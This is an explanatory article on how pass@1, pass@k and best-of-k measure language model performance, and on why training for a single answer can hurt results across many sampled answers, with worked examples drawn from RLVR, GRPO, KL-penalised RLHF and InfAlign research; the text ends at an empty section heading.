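# When the best policy for one answer is not the best policy for many: pass@1, pass@k and best-of-k in language model training

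## What do pass@1, pass@k and best-of-k measure?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. The model therefore has a probability distribution over answers to each prompt, so someone who sends the same prompt twice may well get one right answer and one wrong one. Researchers who train models by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding good outputs, call this distribution the policy.

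Most users ask a model once and use the answer they get. But a programmer with a set of tests, or a mathematician with a proof checker, can ask a hundred times and keep whichever answer passes. They need only one good answer in the hundred, whereas someone who asks once needs the typical answer to be good. A model that is better for one kind of user is therefore not always better for the other. Developers usually train models to give a good single answer, and this may lower the chance of success over many attempts, as Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

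### From one attempt to k attempts

Take a problem whose answers a checker can mark right or wrong, and let p be the probability that one sampled answer is right. Pass@1 is p, averaged over the problems in a test set. It is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. The definition assumes independent samples: the model produces each answer from the same prompt, and no answer influences another. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 - p, all k fail with probability (1 - p)^k, and so for one prompt

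pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presented Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code from GitHub. The paper prints three of its test problems, for which the chance p that a single program from Codex would pass the tests is 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Applying the formula to these values gives the following results.

| Problem | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
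|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Middling | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| Hard | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 |
| Average | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 |

Nearly all the improvement from the first ten attempts is on the middling problem. The hard problem needs a hundred attempts to reach a two-in-five chance of being solved. The bottom row gives pass@k for the whole test set, which is calculated by applying the formula to each problem and then averaging the results. Applying the formula to the average pass@1 of 0.358 would give 0.988 at k = 10, instead of the correct 0.631.

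Two models with the same accuracy on a single attempt can benefit very differently from extra attempts. Suppose model A always solves half of the problems in a test set and never solves the rest, while model B has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. With ten independent attempts per problem, A still solves only the same half, so its pass@10 is also 0.5. B fails a problem only if all ten attempts fail, so its pass@10 is 1 - 0.5^10, or about 0.999.

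*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's pass@k is never below its pass@1 and never above the value of 1 - (1 - p)^k when p is the model's average pass@1. The upper bound holds because the curve flattens as p rises, so success spread evenly over the problems gives a higher pass@k than the same amount of success concentrated on a few. Model A is exactly at the lower bound and model B exactly at the upper. A model with a pass@1 of 0.5 could therefore have a pass@10 anywhere from 0.5 to 0.999.

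When k is large, researchers often use the term coverage for the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The term comes from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which reports experiments with up to 10,000 answers per problem. On a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of the small open model Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. A coverage figure means little without the number of attempts because, as Brown and colleagues point out, any model that gives every string of text a probability above zero would reach full coverage with unlimited samples. Model A, with its chances of exactly zero, is an idealisation. In practice, when a model "cannot" solve a problem, p is usually above zero but too small for a correct answer to be likely in any practical number of attempts.

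The best way to sample also depends on k. Most systems have a temperature setting, which controls how randomly each token is drawn. For one mid-sized version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1, while 0.8 gave the best pass@100. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, and pass@k doesn't penalize wrong answers as long as at least one answer is right.

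### Where the measure came from, and how to estimate it

Pass@k comes from research on code generation. Researchers had long scored a generated program by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, but two programs can look quite different and do the same thing. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) ran the programs instead. Its system translated line-by-line descriptions into C++, and the paper reported the "success rate at B", the share of tasks for which the system found a working program within B trials. However, the system tried candidates in order of probability rather than drawing them independently. Pass@k in its present form dates from the Codex paper (Chen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 handwritten Python problems, each with unit tests (short programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected one). Codex solved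 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

Nobody can observe p directly, so pass@k needs an estimate. The obvious method is to draw k answers per problem and see whether any passes, but the result then jumps about a good deal from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues drew more answers than they needed, n = 200 for values of k up to 100, counted the number c of correct ones, and computed

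1 - C(n-c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers, out of the n at hand, that contain nothing but wrong answers.

Say a model gives 10 answers to a problem, 2 of them correct, and we want pass@3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three answers, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain only wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 - 56/120, or 0.533. A simpler estimate uses 2/10 as the value of p in the first formula, which gives 1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488. This is lower because it is equivalent to putting each answer back into the pool before drawing the next, so the same wrong answer can be drawn twice. Chen and colleagues proved that their estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is 1 - (1 - p)^k. The simpler estimate is too low on average, and in their simulations some of the gap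 remained even when n was more than five times k.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) says the estimator requires the n answers to be independent draws from the model and n to be reasonably large relative to k. At n = k, the formula is the same as the noisy method, since it returns 1 if any answer passed and 0 otherwise. The paper also criticises using n for the number of test cases that one program faces. The result is not pass@k, because a program's tests are not separate attempts.

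### Picking one answer out of k

If three of a hundred answers are right, pass@k counts the problem as solved, but the user still has to find one of them. Best-of-k adds this step by sampling k answers and keeping the one that a judge ranks highest. The judge may be a checking program, a person, or a reward model, which is a network that scores each answer. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as best-of-k with an oracle judge that already knows the tests. Pass@k is therefore an upper bound for any method of choosing one answer from the k, and best-of-k reaches it with a perfect checker.

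Without such a checker, people use other methods to choose an answer, such as majority voting or a reward model. Majority voting takes the most common final answer. Suppose that of a hundred samples for a maths problem, forty end in 12, thirty-five end in 15, three end in the correct answer, 18, and the rest are scattered. Majority voting picks 12, and drawing more samples would only make that result more certain. A reward model can pick 18, but only if it scores one of the three correct samples above all ninety-seven wrong ones.

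The differences are large in practice. Codex-S, a version of Codex further trained on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 44.5% when Chen and colleagues kept the sample with the highest average log-probability per token under the model, and 77.5% when they used the unit tests to choose. Brown and colleagues found a wider gap on a set of competition maths problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the best result from voting or a reward model rose from 40.50% to 41.41%.

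If a task has a reliable checker, as formal proofs do, pass@k is the success rate a user would get with k attempts. Without a checker, pass@k still measures whether the model can produce a correct answer in k attempts, but a user might not be able to tell which answer is correct. Yue and colleagues deliberately use it in this second way because they want to know which problems a model can solve at all, and a method such as majority voting would miss correct answers that lost the vote.

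Best-of-k also applies to tasks such as writing a summary or a poem, where answers are better or worse rather than right or wrong. It is the expected highest score among k answers. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the highest score is 1 exactly when at least one answer is right, so best-of-k equals pass@k.

### Two kinds of training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's comparisons of answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how 40 hired contractors wrote example answers for the model InstructGPT to imitate, then ranked several of its outputs for the same prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer, then adjusted the policy so that its answers would score well on the reward model. Lambert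 (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the goal as the expected reward minus β times KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π is the policy in training and π_ref is a reference policy, usually the model as it stood when this stage began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. A larger β strengthens this KL penalty and keeps the policy closer to where it started. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty is used because the reward model is only an approximation of human judgement, and a policy that maximises the score alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

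Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checking function. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name and kept the rest of the RLHF objective, though the KL penalty is optional in RLVR. Usually an answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes the check, for instance if the final number matches the known solution or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), most RLVR systems of the time used it, and Lambert describes newer variants that keep its central idea. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers, 64 in the original paper. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive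 result more probable and answers with a negative result less probable. If 2 answers in a group of 8 are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about -0.58. If all 8 are correct or all 8 are wrong, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from the question in that round. The older algorithm PPO, which Ouyang and colleagues used, needs a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean instead.

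Both kinds of training score each sampled answer by itself. GRPO uses the whole group only to work out what counts as above average. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 whether it is the only correct one in the group or a near copy of five others, and no answer gets extra reward for solving the problem in a different way from the rest. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) concludes that independent rewards optimise pass@1. With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected reward on a prompt is p, and its average over prompts is pass@1. Models A and B would both have an expected reward of 0.5, so the objective does not favour B, although a user with a checker and ten attempts would solve about twice as many problems with B as with A.

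## When does the best policy for one answer differ from the best policy for k answers?

On a single prompt with right and wrong answers, pass@1 and pass@k never conflict. Pass@k is 1 - (1 - p)^k, where p is the chance that one answer is right, and it rises with p for every k. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.3, for example, raises pass@10 from 0.893 to 0.972. A policy that always gives a right answer has a pass@k of 1 for every k, so more variety could not improve it. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) states as a lemma that, on one problem, raising pass@k for any one value of k raises it for all the others.

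Barakat and colleagues look at the gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that a quantity rises fastest. For any one prompt, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of pass@1 multiplied by k(1 - p)^(k-1), which is never negative. So on that prompt, each small training step for eight answers pushes the model in the same direction as a step for one answer, but with a different strength. At k = 8, the multiplier is about 7.5 when p is 0.01 and only 0.06 when p is 0.5.

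With graded scores, the policy with the higher average can have the lower expected best of k. Suppose one policy always writes a summary that scores 0.6, while another writes summaries that score 1 or 0 with equal probability. The first has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.5, but the second has the higher expected best of two, 0.75 against 0.6. A policy that always wrote the summary scoring 1 would still beat both at every k.

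A real conflict therefore arises only when something stops the policy from giving the best answer every time. There are four main obstacles. The policy may be unable to identify which answer will be judged right. The judges may disagree, so no single answer suits all of them. Prompts share the model's parameters, so a change that helps on one prompt can hurt performance on another. Finally, the training objective may include a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, such as the KL penalty.

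Chen, Raventós and colleagues compare a model like model A above, which always solves one of two problems and never the other, with a model that has a 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. The second model has a lower pass@1 (0.1 against 0.5) but a higher pass@k from k = 7 onwards. It is useful only because the first model always fails on one of the two problems.

### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

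The KL penalty can make the best policy for one answer differ from the best policy for k answers even on a single prompt. Without the penalty, the best p is 1 for every k. With it, the best p is the point where the benefit of a further increase no longer exceeds the added penalty, and that benefit depends on k. Raising p by 0.01 always adds 0.01 to the chance that a single answer is correct, but it adds about 0.08 to the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct when p is near zero, and only about 0.0006 when p is 0.5.

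Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, worked out the best policy exactly for right-or-wrong rewards. Let p_ref be the reference policy's chance of a right answer, and β the strength of the penalty. The best chance p* is the one solution of

k(1 - p*)^(k-1) = β log[ p*(1 - p_ref) / (p_ref(1 - p*)) ].

The left side is the gain from a small increase in p, and the right side is the resulting increase in the KL penalty. With β = 0.5 and a prompt that the reference policy solves half the time, the best p is 0.88 for one answer but only 0.52 for eight, because eight attempts at p = 0.5 almost always include a correct one. On a hard prompt with p_ref = 0.01, the best p is 0.07 for one answer and 0.20 for eight. Under the same penalty, p therefore rises more on the easier prompt when k = 1 and more on the harder prompt when k = 8.

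In the solution of Matrenok and colleagues, the best policy for k answers multiplies the reference probability of every right answer to a prompt by the same factor, so it doesn't make the right answers more varied. If the reference policy uses one correct method nine times as often as another, the best policy keeps that nine-to-one ratio. The value of k affects only the total probability of the right answers.

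### Hedging when the right answer is uncertain

The best policy can also change with k because it is uncertain which answer is right. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts records by date, without giving the order. The programmer's tests require oldest first in 60% of such cases and newest first in 40%. The prompt is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which function will pass. A maths problem has a fixed answer, but there is similar uncertainty when the model can't work it out. Across many problems that the model handles in the same way, its top answer might be right 60% of the time and its second answer 40%.

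Let q_i be the probability that answer i is right, and p_i the probability that the policy gives it on each independent attempt. Exactly one answer is right. At least one of the k attempts gives answer i with probability 1 - (1 - p_i)^k, so the overall chance of success is the sum over all answers of

q_i(1 - (1 - p_i)^k).

The probabilities p_i must add up to 1, so giving one answer more often means giving another less often. If the policy moves a tiny amount of probability from answer j to answer i, the sum changes in proportion to

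q_i(1 - p_i)^(k-1) - q_j(1 - p_j)^(k-1).

At the optimum no such move can help, so q_i(1 - p_i)^(k-1) must be the same for every answer the policy uses. This quantity is the probability that answer i is right and that none of the other k - 1 attempts gives it. When k = 1 there are no other attempts, so the quantity is q_i and the policy should always give the answer most likely to be right.

For the sorting function, q = (0.6, 0.4). Always writing the oldest-first version succeeds 60% of the time at every k, since repeating the same function never helps. Let p be the probability of writing the oldest-first version. For k = 2, the condition is 0.6(1 - p) = 0.4p, which gives p = 0.6. Compared with always writing the oldest-first version, this policy raises pass@2 from 0.6 to 0.76 but lowers pass@1 from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The table gives the best policy for other values of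 k.

| k | Share of oldest-first answers | pass@1 | pass@k | pass@k if always oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.520 | 0.760 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.551 | 0.510 | 0.879 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.525 | 0.505 | 0.970 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.511 | 0.502 | 0.999 | 0.600 |

As k grows, the policy's shares approach one half each, even though one version is still right more often than the other. Rearranging the condition gives (1 - p_i)/(1 - p_j) = (q_j/q_i)^(1/(k-1)), where the exponent shrinks towards zero as k grows, so the ratio approaches 1. At k = 2 the shares equal the probabilities of being right, but only because there are two answers. With three answers and q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the best shares at k = 2 are two thirds, one third and zero. The third answer still gets no attempts at k = 3, but it gets about 11% of them at k = 4.

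*RSPO* (2025), which proposes a training method for pass@k, also argues that a policy has a limited amount of probability to divide among answers. Once a policy gives the right answer half the time, ten attempts almost always include it, so putting more probability on that answer barely raises pass@10, and that probability could go to other answers instead. This favors hedging only if another answer might be right. If a model is certain of the answer and has no other prompts to consider, it loses nothing by giving that answer every time.

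Two researchers solved the same problem in full for a quite different setting. Collet and Korman (2018), in *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, consider k animals that each choose a patch of food without knowing where the others will go. The group gets the value of every patch that at least one animal visits. If f(x) is the value of patch x, the total has the form of the sum above, with f(x) in place of q_i. The authors proved that the optimum is unique and gave a formula for it:

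p(x) = 1 - α / f(x)^(1/(k-1)),

for the best W patches, and zero for the rest. The constant α makes the probabilities add up to 1, and W is the cut-off that excluded the third answer in the example above.

Collet and Korman also asked which rewards would lead selfish animals to this optimum. If every animal at a patch gets the patch's full value, however many others are there, they all go to the richest patch, and the group may get only about 1/k of what it could. If an animal gets the value only when it is alone at the patch, the animals settle on exactly the best spread. Standard reinforcement learning on language models is like the first rule, because a right answer gets its full reward even when the rest of the group has given the same answer.

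Chen, Raventós and colleagues applied the idea to language models and later based a training loss on it. They proved upper and lower bounds on the probability that the best policy gives to its most likely answer. Both bounds fall as k grows. For q = (0.6, 0.4) and k = 2, the bounds are 0.5 and 0.6, and the optimum is 0.6.

Their experiments suggest that real models can become too confident in this sense. They fine-tuned the open model Llama-3-8B on 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset, training it to imitate the reference answers without writing out its reasoning. The table shows the model's results on 500 test problems after each pass through the training data.

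| Passes through the data | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@k at about 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Pass@1 rose throughout while pass@256 fell by about a third. The model also gave increasing probability to the answer found by choosing the likeliest token at each step, and by the end only a small fraction of its highly confident answers were correct. This fits the hedging account. High confidence does no harm on the training problems, because the model has seen their answers. On new problems the model is just as confident but usually wrong, so most of its attempts repeat the same few wrong answers.

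The effect was much weaker when the model learned to write out its reasoning first. Over five passes, pass@1 rose from 4.3% to 9.9%. Pass@64 rose from 51.2% to 61.7% after three passes, then fell to 60.9%, a drop within the margin of error. Both experiments trained the model to imitate reference solutions, so they show that the conflict can arise in training but do not measure its size in reinforcement learning.

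### Independent attempts and coordinated sets

Even the best hedging policy wastes some attempts on duplicates. In the sorting example, two independent attempts at the optimal shares produce the same version 52% of the time. Two independent attempts succeed at most 76% of the time, but if the programmer asked for both versions in one reply, one of them would be certain to pass.

A model that can't see its other attempts can't coordinate them, so it has to rely on randomness to avoid repeating itself, which lowers its chance of success on any one attempt. A model that writes both answers together avoids this reduction, since it can put the oldest-first version at the top, and a user who reads only that one gets a correct answer 60% of the time.

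How much coordination helps depends on how many plausible answers there are compared with k. With two answers and ten attempts, independent sampling succeeds 99.9% of the time. With a hundred equally likely answers and a hundred attempts, it succeeds 63% of the time, while trying each answer once always succeeds. Collet and Korman proved that the best independent policy always achieves more than 1 - 1/e, or about 63%, of what a fully coordinated group achieves, so coordination can't help much more than it does in this example.

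The loss in time can be larger. Korman and Rodeh (2017) study k searchers who look for a treasure in a row of boxes, each opening one box per step (*Parallel Search with no Coordination*). If a coordinated team needs T steps on average, their method for searchers who don't communicate needs at most 10 + 4(1 + 1/k)^2 T. For a large team and a long search, this bound is about four times T.

A language model can coordinate its answers by writing them one after another in the same reply. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the model conditions each new answer on the earlier ones, so it can avoid repeating them. Independent samples tend to be small variations on whichever answer the policy makes most likely. But a model that can avoid repetition may not do so. When the paper trained a model to write several answers per reply and scored them with a single fixed reward, the variety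 of the answers stopped growing early in training.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained one version of the open model Qwen3-8B to give a single answer, using ordinary RLVR, and another to give a set of distinct answers in one reply, with a reward for each correct one. They then compared three independent samples from the first model with a set of three answers from the second. On short Python tasks, the set contained an average of 1.35 correct programs, compared with 0.98 for the independent samples, and 2.98 distinct programs, compared with 2.09. The set also used less than half as many tokens, 235 against 512, because the model did not have to restart its reasoning for each program.

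On these tasks, asking for a set did not make the answers more varied. When Puri and colleagues prompted the single-answer model to list three programs, it produced 1.93 distinct ones on average, slightly fewer than in independent samples. On a medical task that required listing possible diagnoses, the same prompt did make nearly all the answers distinct, and training on sets then made more of them correct.

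Producing a coordinated set can also make the single answer less accurate. On the medical task, one independent sample was correct 50% of the time, while the first diagnosis in a trained set was correct only 42% of the time. On the programming tasks, the first answer improved from 29% to 49%. The sorting example, where the set improves without making the single answer less accurate, therefore holds for an ideal policy, and a trained model may or may not achieve the same result.

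### Choosing a set when only its best member counts

Each further attempt adds less to the chance of success than the one before, because it matters only if all the earlier ones have failed. If p = 0.17, the first attempt adds 0.17, the second 0.141 and the tenth 0.032. A function of sets with diminishing returns is called submodular, which means that adding an item to a set never increases the function by more than adding the same item to one of its subsets. The value of the best answer in a set is submodular. A near copy of an answer might be valuable alone, yet add nothing to a set that already contains the original.

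Economists studied this problem long before it came up in language model training. In *Simultaneous Search*, Chade and Smith (2006) describe a student who has to apply to several colleges at once and will attend the best one that admits them. In one of their examples, the student can apply to two of three colleges.

| College | Value to the student | Chance of admission | Expected value alone |
|---|---|---|---|
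| First | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.48 | 1.0 | 0.48 |

The second and third colleges are the best individual choices, but together they are worth only 0.498, because the student is certain of a place at the third and the second is barely better. The first and third together are worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.532, even though the first college alone has by far the lowest expected value. Chade and Smith proved that the best set is never less ambitious than the set of best individual choices, and is sometimes more ambitious. They also proved that the student can find the best set by choosing the best single college, then repeatedly adding the college that most increases the set's value.

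Both results hold only if the colleges decide independently, or nearly so. If two colleges always admit the same students, applying to both is no better than applying to the preferred one. The student may then do better by adding a safer college, even one with a lower expected value than either. Language model answers are often correlated in the same way, since two solutions that use the same flawed method will usually both fail.

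Kleinberg and Raghu (2015), in *Team Performance with Test Scores*, ask whether an organiser can choose a good team by testing candidates one at a time, when the team's result is that of its best member. A team of k people chosen by average score can be worse than the best team by a factor of k. For example, suppose some candidates always score slightly above 1, while others score 1,000 once in a thousand tries and 0 otherwise. The steady candidates have the higher average, but a team of ten of them scores only about 1, while ten of the others have an expected best score of almost 10.

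A better test scores each candidate by the expected best result of k tries, which is the candidate's own best-of-k score. Kleinberg and Raghu proved that selecting by this score always gives a team within a constant factor of the best possible one, however large the team is. The guarantee is loose, as their proof shows only that the factor is below 30. No test of individuals can guarantee a factor better than 9/8.

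This success depends on the candidates' results being independent. Kleinberg and Raghu also consider teams whose value is the number of different perspectives that the members bring. They prove that no method of scoring candidates individually can guarantee a team within any constant factor of the best, because individual scores don't reflect what the members have in common. Repeatedly choosing the candidate who would add the most to those already chosen always gives at least 63% of the best possible value.

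## Why does training on a reward model for one answer fall short under best-of-k?

A convenient measure of the quality of a summary or chat reply is its rank, the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score lower on the reward model. An answer at rank 0.80 scores higher than 80% of them. Suppose a steady policy always gives an answer at rank 0.80, while a variable policy gives one at rank 1.0 or 0.5 with equal probability. The table shows the expected rank of the best answer.

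| k | Steady policy | Variable policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

With one draw, these numbers are also the win rates against a single answer from the reference policy, so training for one answer favors the steady policy. If the reference policy also gets four draws, an answer at rank 0.80 beats all four with probability 0.8^4, or about 0.41, so the steady policy loses more often than it wins. The variable policy wins 94% of the time.

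The KL penalty limits how far training can move the policy from the reference policy, and the best way to use that movement depends on k.

### Measuring the win rate after selection

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) changes the training objective to match how people will use the model. It draws k answers from the policy in training and k from the reference policy, selects the highest-reward answer from each group, and measures how often the trained policy's answer beats the reference policy's. The objective is this win rate minus β times the KL divergence between the two policies. The KL penalty applies to the policy before selection, because the model must remain useful for tasks where nobody selects among answers.

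*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives some independent support for choosing win rate over average score. It argues that win rate is often the more natural goal for reward models trained on pairwise comparisons, and proves that best-of-k is optimal for win rate among methods that sample answers and then score them. However, best-of-k can still select answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

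Ordinary RLHF can't optimise the new target directly, since the value of an answer now depends on what else the policy might draw. Balashankar and colleagues prove that some other reward, used in ordinary RLHF, would lead to the same optimum. The proof is short. For any reward R, the best policy in ordinary RLHF gives each answer its reference probability times e^(R/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Let π* be the policy that is best after selection, and set

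R(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)).

Putting this R into the RLHF solution gives π*. The proof shows that a suitable reward exists, but the formula for that reward depends on π*, the policy that training is supposed to find.

A second, more useful theorem shows that R(y) must equal the rate at which the win rate after selection rises as answer y becomes more probable, measured at the optimum. The reward and the policy therefore depend on each other and have to be solved for together. That is infeasible over all the texts a language model could write, so Balashankar and colleagues reduce the problem to a single number per answer.

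### From scores to ranks

The number is the rank defined above, with ties counting as half a win. Balashankar and colleagues call this step calibration. A reward model might score the answers to one prompt between -4 and 4, and the answers to another between 1.0 and 1.2. Training on raw scores would then concentrate on the first prompt just because its scores are more spread out. Ranks run from 0 to 1 on both prompts, and two reward models that order the answers the same way give the same ranks.

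Ranks also simplify the mathematics. By definition, a tenth of the reference policy's answers fall in each tenth of the scale, whatever the prompt, model or reward model. This holds exactly if no two answers tie and no single answer has a noticeable probability. Researchers can then work out the right reward once, on a toy model whose "answers" are numbers between 0 and 1, and use it in every case.

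Under the same assumptions, best-of-k gives an answer y with probability

k × π(y) × rank(y)^(k-1),

where the rank is now among the policy's own answers. Any of the k draws may be y, and the other k - 1 must all score lower. With k = 4, an answer in the middle of the policy's range comes out half as often as in a single draw, since 4 × 0.5^3 = 0.5. An answer at rank 0.9 comes out 2.9 times as often.

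The best reward for training follows from this. Let u be an answer's rank among reference answers and F(u) the share of the trained policy's answers at or below that rank. The reward should rise with u at the rate

k^2 × (F(u) × u)^(k-1).

For k = 1, the rate is 1 everywhere, so the reward is the rank. For k = 4, at the start of training when F(u) = u, the rate is 0.25 at rank 0.5, 8.5 at rank 0.9 and 16 at rank 1. Improving a mid-ranked answer has little value because such an answer is rarely the best of four.

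F(u) changes as the policy changes, so Balashankar and colleagues alternated between computing the reward and the policy until both stopped changing. They found that a simple exponential, e^(5u) for best-of-2 and e^(10u) for best-of-4, does almost as well as the exact solution. Both exponentials are nearly flat when u is low and steep when u is high.

With their formulas, we can compare rewards at an equal distance from the reference policy. The table uses a KL divergence of 0.69, that of a policy that discards the worse half of the reference answers and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

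| Policy | Win rate, one answer each | Win rate, best of 4 each |
|---|---|---|
| Worse half discarded | 75.0% | 68.7% |
| Trained on log(rank) | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| Trained on rank | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| Trained on e^(10 × rank) | 75.0% | 90.4% |

Training on the rank is optimal for one answer, and training on the logarithm is very close to it. Training on the exponential scores about six points lower with one answer but about seven points higher with the best of four. The resulting policy is much like the variable one at the start of this section. About 22% of its answers come from the worse half of the reference scale, compared with 7% for the policy trained on rank, but 13% come from the top hundredth, compared with 5%.

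The extra variety is in the answers' quality and may not extend to their content. Two answers of equal rank get the same reward, so they keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy, as right answers did in Matrenok and colleagues' solution. The same mathematics covers the worst of k answers, which matters when an attacker samples repeatedly and keeps the most harmful reply.

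### How well the method worked on dialogue and summaries

Balashankar and colleagues tested the method with Google's PaLM-2 S as both the policy and the reward model. They drew 100 reference answers for each training prompt to estimate the ranks, applied an exponential to them, and trained with PPO. When they compared the best of four answers from each model, the method's win rate was up to 3 percentage points higher than the best alternative's on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, and up to 8 points higher on summaries of Reddit posts. The alternatives included RLHF on raw scores and several methods built to maximise the win rate of a single answer.

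The exponential doesn't have to match k exactly. On the helpfulness data, e^(5u) was better for best-of-2 and e^(10u) for best-of-4, as the toy model predicted, but both beat the alternatives at k = 2, 4 and 32. Calibration also helped without selection. Training on the plain rank gave higher single-answer win rates than the alternatives on helpfulness and harmlessness, and similar ones on summaries.

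GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same prompt, already does something like calibration. Balashankar and colleagues tested a restricted version that drew 100 comparison answers per prompt from a fixed policy. It did about as well as their own method for one answer but worse for the best of four. This fits the theory, since comparing answers within a prompt puts them on a common scale but doesn't give extra weight to the top of that scale.

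The main weakness of these experiments is that a larger model, PaLM-2 M, judged the results instead of people. It agreed with human preferences 76% to 78% of the time, which is respectable because human raters often agree with each other less than 77% of the time on these tasks. But it was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward model and belongs to the same model family, so the two may make some of the same mistakes. A policy that exploited a shared mistake would appear to win.

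The estimate of rank is also coarse at the top, where the exponential is steepest and precision matters most. Any answer that beats all 100 reference answers gets rank 1, whether it is the best in two hundred or the best in ten thousand.

### Imitating the best of k with a single answer

Sampling k answers takes about k times as much compute as sampling one. To avoid this, Amini, Vieira and colleagues fine-tune a model so that a single draw imitates the result of best-of-k (*Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, 2025). This approach is called best-of-k distillation, and BoNBoN and BOND are two other examples. Unlike InfAlign, which prepares a model for selection, distillation aims to make selection unnecessary.

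Balashankar and colleagues show that distillation amounts to RLHF with the logarithm of an answer's rank, log(u), as the reward. This reward multiplies the answer's reference probability by u^(1/β). With β = 1/3 the multiplier is u^3, which is how best-of-4 reweights the reference answers.

The best of k is a good target to imitate because it wins often while staying fairly close to the reference policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove two bounds:

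- The KL divergence between best-of-k and the reference policy is at most log k - (k-1)/k.
- The win rate of best-of-k against one reference answer is at most k/(k+1).

The second bound holds because, among k + 1 answers drawn from the reference policy, each is equally likely to be the best. Best-of-k gets k of them and the reference policy gets the other, so best-of-k wins k times out of k + 1, apart from ties. For k = 4, the bounds are 0.64 for the divergence and 80% for the win rate, and for k = 100 they are 3.62 and 99%. Best-of-4 is close to the best possible trade-off, since no policy with a divergence of 0.64 could have a win rate above about 80.4% if ties are negligible.

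Earlier papers treated the first bound as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues disprove this with a model that has only two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. However large k is, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, because selection can at most return the good answer every time. The win rate never exceeds 75%, because the reference policy also gives the good answer half the time, which results in a tie. Both bounds are close to the true values when the k draws rarely repeat an answer, as with long summaries, but they can be far off when most draws are the same, as with a question about the capital of France.

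In controlled text generation, Amini and colleagues found that their method gave the best available trade-off between reward and KL divergence more often than other alignment methods did. A distilled model also improves with further sampling. If one draw from it imitates the reference policy's best of four, its own best of four is like the reference policy's best of sixteen. The distilled model's best of four then beats the reference policy's best of four 16 times out of 20, or 80%, the same rate as with one answer each. This is why the logarithm has the same number in both columns of the table above. A model trained for best-of-4 increases its lead over the reference policy as k grows, while the distilled model's lead stays the same.

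### Including the selector in training

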